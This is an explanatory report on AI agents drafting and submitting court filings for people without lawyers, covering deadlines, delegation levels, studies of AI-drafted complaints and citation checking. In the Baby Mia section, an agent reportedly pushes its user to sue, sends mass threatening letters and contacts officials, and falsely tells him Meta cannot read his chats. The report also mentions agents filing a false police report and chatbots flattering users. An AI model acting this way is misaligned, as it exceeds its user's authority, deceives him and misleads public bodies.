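# AI agents that file court documents for people without lawyers

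## How a court filing works and what an agent can do in it

A court filing is a document that someone submits to a court for the official record of a case. In the United States, many people who file have no lawyer. The National Center for State Courts' *Self-represented efiling* (2022) includes an estimate that 65 to 100 percent of parties in civil matters are self-represented litigants, meaning they conduct their own cases, with the share depending on the type of case and the place.

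Many people without lawyers now use AI systems to write their court papers. A chatbot returns text, which the user still has to submit to the court. An AI agent can carry out a task over several steps using tools such as a browser, an email account or the user's logins, so in principle it could submit the paper too. A filing is agent-drafted if an AI system wrote it and a person submitted it, and agent-submitted if the system itself sent it to the court, usually through the user's account. Courts have so far dealt mostly with agent-drafted filings, and most of the known cases are American.

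### One debt case, step by step

Suppose a woman in California stops paying her credit card bill, and a collection company buys the debt and sues her. On April 10, 2026, a process server hands her a summons, which is the court's notice that she must respond, and a complaint, which states the company's allegations and what it demands.

Her first problem is the deadline. California gives her 30 days to respond, which end on Sunday, May 10, so her response is due on Monday, May 11. If the server had instead left the papers with a flatmate and mailed a second copy, the 30 days would have started ten days after the mailing. A California tenant facing eviction has only ten court days. If the woman misses her deadline, the company can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without any contest over whether she owes the money.

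The next step is to identify the court and the form. The company has already picked the court, so she copies the court's name and the case number from the summons. The form she needs is an answer, and California's courts publish a fill-in version. Someone who starts a case also has to choose the court. Ebron (2026) writes in *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* that a case in the wrong court gets dismissed and the wrong form sends the filer back to the start.

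Then she drafts the answer, in which she admits or denies what the company alleges and lists her defenses. One defense might be that the company sued too late, since California allows four years for most claims on a written contract. If she leaves a defense out, she may lose the right to raise it. An AI system can help a good deal here, for instance by finding the date of the last payment in a stack of statements. Hallucinated citations (cases, quotations or holdings that the AI system made up or misstated) tend to appear in motions, which are requests that the judge order something, because motions usually need case law and answers rarely do.

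A person without a lawyer signs their own court papers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a paper vouches for it after reasonable inquiry, and the court may sanction them if it doesn't meet the rule's standards. States have similar rules. It is less clear who counts as the signer when an agent types the name.

She also has to pay a fee, or ask the court to waive it because her income is low. The National Center for State Courts found in 2022 that at least 23 states, not including California, took waiver requests through their e-filing systems. An agent with a payment card can easily pay the fee, but only the user can confirm the statements about her income and household in a waiver request.

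She can then take the paper to the clerk's counter, post it or, where the court allows, upload it through an e-filing account. The National Center for State Courts counted eight states that barred self-represented people from e-filing in 2022: Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey, New Mexico, South Carolina and South Dakota. Some have probably lifted the ban since, as Missouri was already planning to. Federal courts vary too. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina limits people without lawyers to certain filing procedures, the first of which is to deliver paper by hand or by post to the clerk in Columbia. Where she can't e-file, an agent would have to arrange printing and postage.

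A clerk reviews an uploaded paper before it counts as filed, and may send it back over a missing fee or the wrong form. Once the clerk accepts it, the paper appears on the docket, the court's official list of everything filed and ordered in the case. An agent should report success only after the clerk accepts the paper, not when the upload finishes.

The woman must then serve the company, which means getting a copy to its lawyer and giving the court proof that she did. If the copy goes by post in California, an adult who is not a party to the case has to mail it and sign the proof. Software can order the postage but cannot take that adult's place. E-filing does not always complete service either. The South Carolina Judicial Department's *S.C. Com'n Pleas Elec. Fil'g Pol. & Guid. 4* requires an e-filed paper to be sent by traditional means to any party outside the electronic system.

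The case has only begun when she files her answer. The company may then send written questions, demand that she admit certain facts, or move for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Each of these sets a new deadline for her to respond. The same South Carolina guideline adds five days to the response period when a paper arrives by electronic notice, just as for mail. In federal court, a party who doesn't respond to a request to admit a fact within 30 days is treated as having admitted it. Someone who files a good answer can still lose by missing a later deadline.

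### Four degrees of delegation

An AI system can do a little of this work or nearly all of it. The user's chance of catching a mistake depends on how much the system does, so it helps to distinguish four levels.

- Drafting: the agent writes the paper, and the user signs it, pays, submits it and serves the other side.
- Form-filling: the agent also goes to the court's website and completes the fields, but it stops at the last screen and the user presses submit.
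- Submission: the agent logs in through the user's account and sends the paper to the court itself.
- Case-running: the agent follows the case for weeks or months and answers motions as they arrive, without waiting for the user.

The main change comes when an agent goes from filling in forms to submitting them. When it only fills them in, the person still has the finished document on her screen and decides whether to send it, even if she does not read it closely. If the agent runs the whole case, she may also lose the choice of whether to file anything at all.

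In late 2026, drafting is the easiest kind of help for laypeople to get. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will each write an answer to a complaint if the user pastes it in. Some companies build legal products for people without lawyers on top of these chatbots. One of them, Courtroom5, has two founders who each went through a civil case without a lawyer. On September 17, 2026, it announced a free app inside ChatGPT with three tools. The first assesses a new case and suggests which claims may apply and which court handles them. The second calculates deadlines, at first for the 15 states with the most civil litigation. The third picks out the two or three things that matter most at the current stage. The app covers civil matters such as debt, evictions and small claims, but not criminal, immigration or bankruptcy cases.

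Ebron, one of the founders, does not list drafting or submitting documents among the free app's functions. The company's paid product offers documents tailored to the user's situation, and she says the company has helped prepare more than 250,000 court documents for more than 12,000 people. But users of the free app can easily move from guidance to drafting, because the app runs in a chat window where they can then ask ChatGPT to write the answer.

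One of the sample questions in Ebron's announcement is almost the case above. A person served with a debt suit in California on April 10 wants to know how long she has to respond. The deadline depends on how the papers reached her, which the question doesn't say, so a good calculator would have to prompt her for that. The announcement is evidence of what the vendor advertises, but it doesn't show whether this calculator does so, and it gives no figures on how often the deadlines are right or how users' cases end.

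The most relevant products for filling in and submitting forms are general-purpose agents. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They are now open to subscribers at $20 a month. Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in September. According to Raw Story's *Trump ally in court after his rogue AI's complaint campaign* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg pitched it in a podcast interview as something that could "help run the business." Neither is a legal product, but a court's e-filing site has a login, some fields, an upload button and a payment page, so an agent that can shop online has most of the skills to use one. Agents have also sent public bodies things that nobody wanted sent. The allegations in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive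 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include a false report to the Philadelphia police.

A particular court's site may block an agent, since sites often check for automated visitors. An agent that can submit a document may still choose the wrong case type from a menu.

Law firms are further along with submission. Companies such as InfoTrack and Clio sell them software that sends finished documents from the firm's case files to the court's e-filing system. Courts have also long had rules for lawyers who don't submit filings themselves. The South Carolina Judicial Department's *S.C. Com'n Pleas Elec. Fil'g Pol. & Guid. 3* lets a supervised assistant file through an attorney's login, and the attorney stays responsible. A layperson's use of an agent differs from this arrangement because the attorney can tell a good filing from a bad one, and most self-represented litigants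 turned to the software because they can't.

Almost no product runs a court case for a layperson. Courtroom5 advertises tools that show users "what to file next," but leaves the filing to them. Garfield AI, a regulated English law firm whose software pursues small debts for creditors, is perhaps the closest. A user could also tell a personal agent to watch an inbox and handle whatever the court sends, which is roughly what one man in South Carolina seems to have done.

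### Lawsuits that people credit to agents

Joe Thomas sells epoxy countertops in Salem, South Carolina, and finds his customers through Facebook ads. His Muse agent, which he named Baby Mia, had run parts of the business for some months, and he gave it access to his Facebook pages. Meta's moderation system identified the agent as a hacker and locked the accounts on November 7, 2026. The county court in Oconee received a lawsuit against Meta on November 16. The suit claims at least $25,000 in lost work and seeks $75,000. "She filed the whole lawsuit herself," Thomas told Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, and said he had done nothing in the case.

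The lawsuit is real, since Koebler got a copy from the court. Thomas's account of who filed it is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), a summary of Koebler's reporting, adds that Thomas signed the paperwork and that the agent pushed him to sue. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… meta* claims less than Thomas does, saying only that the agent "helped prepare" the suit. It is unclear whether Baby Mia sent the papers to the clerk and, if so, how.

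South Carolina's rules make an electronic submission by the agent unlikely. A claim of this size belongs in the Court of Common Pleas, the state's main civil trial court. In the rules as they stood in November 2024, the South Carolina Judicial Department's *S.C. Com'n Pleas Elec. Fil'g Pol. & Guid. 1* defines an authorized e-filer as a licensed South Carolina attorney, and *S.C. Com'n Pleas Elec. Fil'g Pol. & Guid. 2* requires e-filing only where a party has an attorney. Under *S.C. Com'n Pleas Elec. Fil'g Pol. & Guid. 5*, anyone else whose signature a document needs must sign by hand. However, the department's help page, *South Carolina E-Filing Support*, has instructions for pro se litigants who forget their passwords, so at least some people without lawyers appear to have accounts. Still, most likely Baby Mia wrote the complaint, Thomas signed it, and it got to the courthouse on paper,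 which would make it an agent-drafted filing.

The agent did more than draft documents. Thomas says it contacted lawyers, regulators, the FBI and members of Congress, sent Meta threatening legal letters and faxed the White House. Scottish Legal News reports that it sent more than 100 emails. Koebler received four of them, three of which went to spam. Senator Tim Scott's office listed "Baby Mia — AI assistant to Joe Thomas" among those to keep informed. After that office stepped in, someone at Meta contacted Thomas, and he soon had his accounts back. The letters seem to have achieved more than the lawsuit, which no court has yet examined. If Thomas really has left the whole case to the agent, its ability to run the case will be tested when Meta responds and he has a deadline to meet.

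He was using Meta's own product to plan his lawsuit against the company, believing that Meta could not read the conversations. The agent had told him that Meta could no longer see them, but Koebler told him this was untrue.

The other lawsuit is much harder to confirm. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, a post spread in which an agent claimed to have sued its owner for emotional distress and unpaid overtime, according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror*. The post doesn't show that a lawsuit was filed, and it may not have come from an agent. A security researcher who examined the site told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether any given post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one.

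Users of Polymarket, a site where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, were also betting on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by February 28. Under the rules, which Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* reproduces, a person could file the suit on an agent's behalf as long as the papers named the agent as the plaintiff. The suit counted even if a judge threw it out. The crypto news site Yellow reported in *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* that the price rose from 19 cents to 45 cents within a day, and that traders had noticed that anyone could file a meritless suit to win the bet. At 19 cents, $190 bought shares that would pay $1,000 if a suit appeared, and in many states a small claims case costs less than $100 to file.

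Something that looked like a lawsuit then appeared. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook*, written in the site's first days, calls it a stunt because an agent is neither a person nor a company and so cannot sue. The last trades on the bet were at 99.9 cents for "Yes," out of a total of about $663,000, so traders were all but certain that some paper naming an agent as plaintiff had reached a US court, though the price doesn't prove that one had. Artificial Lawyer names neither the filer nor the outcome, and nobody can check either without a case number. A person almost certainly filed it, since someone had to deal with the clerk and the fee, and the betting rules gave people a reason to. A court would probably dismiss such a case because an agent cannot legally sue, but that is a guess about the outcome here.

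The public record of agent-submitted filings by laypeople consists of only one real lawsuit, which a man signed and credits to his agent, and one apparent stunt with no known filer. Neither shows an AI system logging in to a court's e-filing account and submitting a document. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because when an agent files through a user's account, the docket lists the user's name just as if she had filed the document herself, and a clerk has no particular reason to ask whether an agent was involved.

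## How many filings are written with AI and how those cases end

Court dockets don't show whether software wrote or submitted a document, so researchers estimate AI use from the number of people who file without a lawyer and the wording of their filings. Three studies from 2026 do this, two on federal courts and one on state courts. Their methods can't distinguish a complaint that an agent submitted from one that a person uploaded, so their figures cover only the use of AI in drafting.

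Estimates differ a lot, but all of them show that AI drafting was rare in 2022 and common by 2026. People who use it don't seem to win more often.

### More people are suing without lawyers

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah, an economist at MIT, and Levy, of the University of Southern California, used administrative records on about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. They found that the share with a self-represented party was about 11% for years, then rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

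*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same thing in 2.8 million filings, counting only plaintiffs. Before the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 11.33% of cases had a self-represented plaintiff, and afterwards 16.94% did. The second figure is an average over almost three years of growth, and by the summer of 2025 the share had reached 22.3%. The share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards. There was no clear jump at the release itself, which fits a technology that people took up gradually.

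These counts don't measure AI use, so the case for AI as a cause rests on which filings grew. The number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Plaintiffs decide whether to go to court, so easier drafting should affect them most. Shah and Levy also sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT. The increase came in types where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment, where much of the work is writing down what happened. There was almost no increase in types where it had been rare, such as patents and product liability, which tend to need experts and long disputes over evidence. The increase was also widespread, with all but six states passing their previous record.

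The most direct evidence of AI-written filings comes from Vermont. Its federal court used to get about 45 self-represented cases a year, but in fiscal year 2024 it got 1,121. Nearly all the new cases came from immigration applicants who wanted a judge to order the government to decide their long-delayed applications. A guide on Reddit told them to have Microsoft Copilot write the petition and then pay a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to polish it. The forum also told people which court to choose, so it contributed to the increase along with the chatbot. Without Vermont, the national share of self-represented cases that year would have been only about half a percentage point lower.

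Most of the additional plaintiffs probably would not have sued otherwise. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall much in either study, and a larger fall would be expected if clients were leaving their lawyers for chatbots. However, new clients could have replaced any who left.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglected the economy and politics. Household debt has climbed since 2021, when filings had already started recovering from the pandemic. The response also points out that self-represented filings in Shah and Levy's own data rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots. Federal agencies also cut back on enforcement in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions by that October, which left more people to bring their own claims.

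This is a fair objection to any claim that AI explains the whole rise. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no group without access to compare with, and Shah and Levy say they don't estimate a causal effect, though they still call the surge "technology-driven" in their conclusion. But the alternatives don't fit the numbers very well either. People who fall behind on debts mostly become defendants, while the growth is among plaintiffs. Hard times can also lead people to sue, for instance after a layoff, but then one would expect more plaintiffs to ask for fee waivers. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The retreat from enforcement in 2025 can't explain the three-point rise in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the presidential election, though it may well explain some of what came later.

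### AI-written text in the complaints

Shah and Levy then sampled 200 federal complaints per year for 2019 through 2026 from CourtListener, a free archive of court records, and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, and that share rose to 3.5% the following year, 10.5% the year after and 18.0% by early 2026.

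The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people, but self-represented plaintiffs are underrepresented because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the archive's documents. If self-represented plaintiffs use AI more than lawyers do, 18% is too low for complaints as a whole. The figure also comes from only 200 complaints, of which 36 were flagged, so the true flagged share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

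Then there are the detector's own mistakes, which come in two kinds. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the false-positive rate as the proportion of human-written text that a detector labels as AI, and the false-negative rate as the proportion of AI text that it labels as human. Call the false-positive rate f. The detection rate, t, is the proportion of AI text that the detector catches, or one minus the false-negative rate. If p is the true share of AI-written complaints, the flagged share q consists of the AI complaints that the detector caught and the human ones that it flagged by mistake:

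q = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Pangram raised one false alarm in 800 older complaints, a false-positive rate (f) of 0.125%. If it flags 18% of complaints (q) and catches 90% of the AI-written ones, the true share is 0.17875 / 0.89875, or about 20%. If the false-positive rate were 5%, forty times as high, the true share would be 0.13 / 0.85, or about 15%. The detection rate makes more difference. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-written complaints, the true share would be about 36% at the low false-positive rate.

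Georgetown Law argues in its response that Pangram, the AI detector Shah and Levy used, is a weak basis for their findings. The benchmark they cite for it contained no legal text. Detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by others, and non-native speakers may be common among self-represented litigants. Paraphrasing can also hide AI text. In one experiment cited in the response, it cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

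The point about legal text is only half right, because the 800 older complaints do test Pangram's false-positive rate on legal text. At a rate of 5%, Pangram should have flagged about 40 of them. But lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so the rate could still be higher for laypeople, especially those writing in a second language. (The response wrongly describes all 1,600 documents as self-represented filings.) Shah and Levy have no test of the detection rate on court documents. That is a serious gap, but missed AI text would make the true share higher, so it doesn't cast much doubt on their finding that AI drafting has become common.

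To measure how much AI text a detector misses, Stanford researchers needed court filings that an AI system had certainly helped write. They used filings from cases in which judges had caught fabricated citations, drawing on a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. The database now covers more than 2,000 decisions, most of them involving self-represented people, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The team collected nearly 1,000 of these filings, according to *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (Focal News, 2026). The team's summary of its work, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (Stanford HAI), says the team combined the filings with control documents to create a benchmark called PhantomDocket.

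Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, so AI detectors have less evidence to work with. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints from 2026, depending on how it was calibrated. The team's method, ScoreMix, estimates how many new filings resemble the ones with fabricated citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. The researchers use the filings with fabricated citations to estimate t in the formula above, and the pre-ChatGPT filings to estimate f.

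The team applied this method to complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* also reports more than a third for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection cases. Focal News reports that the share among self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed there also showed signs of AI.

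People who file fabricated citations didn't check the chatbot's output. Someone who edits a chatbot's draft carefully may produce text that looks different, and ScoreMix may miss it, so 72% could be too low. The figure could also be too high, because many of the known AI filings come from self-represented people, and the method might pick up how laypeople write as well as how chatbots write. That can't be the main explanation, though, because laypeople's style would hardly change enough in two years to raise the figure from 19% to 72%. A bigger problem is that Santa Clara County, which contains much of Silicon Valley, is unlikely to be typical. The study also measures how people draft their complaints, so it doesn't show whether AI led anyone to sue.

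Cohen-Sasson built a detector and ran it on 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It scores each complaint on three features that earlier research associates with AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so he subtracts the share of older complaints that the detector would have flagged. That leaves 13.9% of complaints written without a form and 4.3% of those on a court's standard form, which has less room for a chatbot's prose.

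The flags rise almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but so would anything else that grew steadily over those years. The overlap between the three features is better evidence. Complaints with all three were 1.3 times as common as chance would predict before ChatGPT, and 2.6 times as common afterwards. That suggests a single source, and a chatbot is the obvious candidate.

| Source | Complaints | Period | Share with signs of AI |
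|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal, by lawyers and self-represented people | Early 2026 | 18% |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal, self-represented, two categories, no standard form | December 2022 to September 2025 | 13.9% |
| Focal News, on the Stanford study | Santa Clara, self-represented, no debt collection | 2026 | 72% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. Cohen-Sasson's figure is an average that includes 2023, when few people used AI for this, and it is not far from the 19% in Santa Clara in 2024. Shah and Levy's figure is recent, but most of the complaints it is based on probably came from lawyers. The national share for self-represented plaintiffs in 2026 is probably well above 18%, though nobody has measured it.

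All three studies examined complaints. The woman in the debt case described earlier might ask ChatGPT to write her answer to the lawsuit, but these figures would not include that answer or any motions she filed later. Most Americans without lawyers have their cases in state courts, where a great many of them are defendants.

### How the cases end

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases brought without lawyers has not detectably changed since ChatGPT's release. They compared outcomes before and after the release because, if AI makes it easier to sue, one would expect weaker cases and more dismissals. Recent cases that have already ended must have been quick, so they counted only cases that ended within 180 days of filing, whatever the year. Judges dismissed, or threw out, about 60% of these before ChatGPT and 63% after. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, clear losses for the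 self-represented side fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Georgetown Law's response suggests that the drop in losses may be a sign that AI is helping. But losses could also have fallen because fewer of the people without lawyers were defendants. Defendants made up 19% of the self-represented cases before ChatGPT and 9% in fiscal year 2025. Courts typically enter a judgment against a defendant who loses, but when a plaintiff has a bad case, they usually dismiss it instead.

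Cohen-Sasson got a less encouraging result when he compared complaints that his detector flagged with ones that it didn't, all filed after ChatGPT's release and all in cases that had ended. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Of the flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. The flagged cases did worse even though their complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words instead of 4.4. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but only 47 flagged cases reached one, so the 6.4% represents three wins.

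The two findings are compatible. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before ChatGPT with all of them after it, and most of the later ones may not have involved AI. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 406 of the 2,317 closed cases (17.5%) were flagged. If judges dismiss those cases 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by 1.3 points (17.5% of 7.5). Shah and Levy saw a rise of three points and reasonably called the rate stable. Their comparison could not have detected a gap the size of Cohen-Sasson's. The studies also cover different cases, since Cohen-Sasson's are limited to two categories and to complaints that don't use a standard form.

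It is much less clear that AI caused the gap. AI use grew quickly, so the flagged cases are newer on average, and new cases that have already ended are disproportionately quick dismissals. Shah and Levy's 180-day limit deals with this bias, but Cohen-Sasson's comparison has no such limit, and he warns that many recent cases are still pending. Part of the 7.5-point gap may disappear once those cases close.

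The people who use AI may also have weaker claims to begin with. Cohen-Sasson suggests that some of them would never have filed without help writing the complaint, and that chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, may convince people that a poor claim is good. Almost 80% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70% of the others, so these are mostly not habitual litigants. He also suggests that the drafting may be to blame, because federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and chatbots supply citations more easily than facts about the user's life. His data can't separate these explanations. Comparing flagged and unflagged cases of the same age and type would help, though a trial that gave AI help to a random half of a group of litigants would be more informative.

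There is no good evidence yet that AI improves a person's chances in court, and some weak evidence links it to worse ones. More people do get something from suing, but that is because more people sue. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, though neither study reports what they were worth.

### The work for judges and clerks

Self-represented cases take about as long as they did before the pandemic, but they generate more docket entries. Shah and Levy counted 46 million entries from the 54 federal districts with complete data. Since late 2022, self-represented cases have on average generated 64% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before ChatGPT. The increase reached 158% in the second quarter of 2025, which was by far the highest figure and the latest quarter they could measure in full.

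Most of the 158% increase comes from a larger number of cases. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 divided by 1.38). Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers also use AI. An entry can be a long motion or a one-line notice, and it can come from the opponent or the judge, so the counts show that more is happening in these cases but don't measure how many hours it takes.

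An agent that submits documents by itself could further increase the number of entries per case, since the user would no longer have to upload each one. This is an extrapolation, because no filing in Shah and Levy's data is identified as an agent's.

In one Minnesota case, AI gave the court far more work but didn't change the result. The Decoder reports that Donald Sauve, 69, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. His first complaint was handwritten, and the court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he filed a typed complaint written with ChatGPT and Claude, plus 50 additional filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis." The court had to read and docket them all. In a 14-page ruling, Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again and told Sauve the court would shred anything more he sent.

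Other judges see some benefit. In The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, Judge Braswell links an increase in filings partly to AI, but also reports better-drafted pleadings. Some contain errors, but she can often follow an argument more easily when AI helped write it. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the Stanford study, likewise told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases, because judges take longer to spot them than invented cases. None of the three studies measured how long judges spend on a case, so it is unknown whether clearer writing saves them more time than the extra documents take up.

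## Checking a draft for false citations

A false citation is easiest to fix before filing, when the user can simply delete it. Suppose the woman in the debt case has filed her answer and the collection company then moves for summary judgment. Her opposition will probably need case law, and a chatbot will supply as many cases as she asks for. She needs to check which of them are real and which support her argument, even if her court is not among those that now require it.

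### Why a model makes up cases

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Citations are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed format. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Here, "997 F.2d 762" means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The number 767 is the pincite, the exact page that supports the point. The brackets give the court and the year.

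Famous cases appear so often in a model's training text that it usually reproduces their citations correctly. An obscure case may appear only a few times or never, but a citation still needs two names, a volume and a page, so the model fills in likely ones. This fits early tests reported by Stanford HAI, in which models did better on prominent cases and, among Supreme Court cases, made the most errors on the oldest and newest.

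*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training also rewards guessing. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. The problem is worse when a user asks for a case that supports her position, because there may be no such case.

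The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, which lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* cited in 2023 as a federal appeals court decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a real case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, was decided by a different court ten years before the invented one's supposed date and has nothing to do with airlines.

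### Four kinds of error

Separating four kinds of error is useful because some take more work to find than others. The first three examples are from real filings that Liu and colleagues collected.

- An invented case: a plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)," which doesn't exist. In a common variant, the name belongs to one case and the numbers to another.
- A real case with an invented quotation: a plaintiff in Colorado quoted a line about courts' power to punish bad faith from the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO*. The decision doesn't contain it.
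- A real case that doesn't support the point: a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, which the decision doesn't address.
- Law that no longer holds: a higher court may have reversed the decision, a later court may have overruled it, or the legislature may have changed the statute.

Errors of the third kind, in which a real authority doesn't support the claim, are common. In October 2026, Demir counted them in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) in Charlotin's database.

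The fourth kind has had much less attention, and the main tests of citation checkers leave it out. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) give some idea of its scale in *NitiBench+*. They examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cite law that has since been amended or repealed. A statute can also be too new for the case. In one of their examples, a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment, and the court refused in 2014 because the law then in force didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model that read the current text wrongly answered that she should get the money.

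### The check, step by step

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and a citation that fails early needs no further work.

The user starts by looking up the citation, for instance by pasting "997 F.2d 762" into CourtListener. If nothing comes up, the case may still be real. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appellate briefs written before ChatGPT, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of those used the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two main paid databases. If 7 of 100 citations in a set of drafts are invented, and the lookup fails for those and for a tenth of the 93 real ones, it fails for about 16 in total, more than half of which are real.

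The next step is a web search for the parties' names. A hit doesn't prove the case is real, because judges who catch a fake case often name it in their rulings. The judge in *Mata* attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text at first, with links to the other fake cases it cited. The user has to open the result and make sure it is the opinion itself. If she still can't find the opinion, she should leave the case out.

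Then she compares the names, the court and the year with the draft. For example, 995 F.2d 348 is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, but one AI-written citation used those numbers for a grand jury case. A mismatch can also be an ordinary typo. Liu and colleagues found a brief from before ChatGPT in which a lawyer had written volume 216 instead of 276. The court also matters because a judge usually doesn't have to follow decisions from another state.

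The third step is to find the quotation by searching the opinion for a few distinctive words. This is free wherever the text is online. Checking the page number is harder, because the official page breaks come from commercial publishers and free copies often lack them.

She then has to read the opinion to check whether the holding (what the court decided) supports her sentence. The opinion may be free, but this step takes judgment because a promising line may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that support in law also depends on jurisdiction, date and procedural setting, so a relevant passage can still be the wrong one to cite.

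The last step is to check the case's later history. Lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case and flags the negative ones. The standard citators, Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, are paid products, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers bill up to $100 per query. CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law. A free search for later opinions that mention the case together with "overruled" may find negative decisions, but it can't rule them out. Many county law libraries let the public use Westlaw or Lexis on site, which is a better option.

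### How well software does these steps

Liu and colleagues built a test for citation checkers from 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 were statements of a case's holding that earlier language models had written, and only 42 of them were right. The researchers then ran several models as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, and scored them on 390 of the texts. The table gives the share of errors that two of these agents caught.

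| Step | Are free sources enough? | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Mostly, but about 10% of real citations are missing | 100% | 93.5% |
| Match the case name | Yes, once the case is found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Find the quotation | Yes, if the opinion is online | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Check the page number | Often not | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Read whether the holding supports the point | Yes, but it takes judgment | 83.2% | 66.4% |
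| Check later history | No | Not tested | Not tested |

The 100% detection rate for invented cases may be a little too high, because the planted fakes cited reporters that don't exist, while a chatbot's fakes usually cite real ones. The misquotations were harder to catch than usual, since the researchers changed only a word or two.

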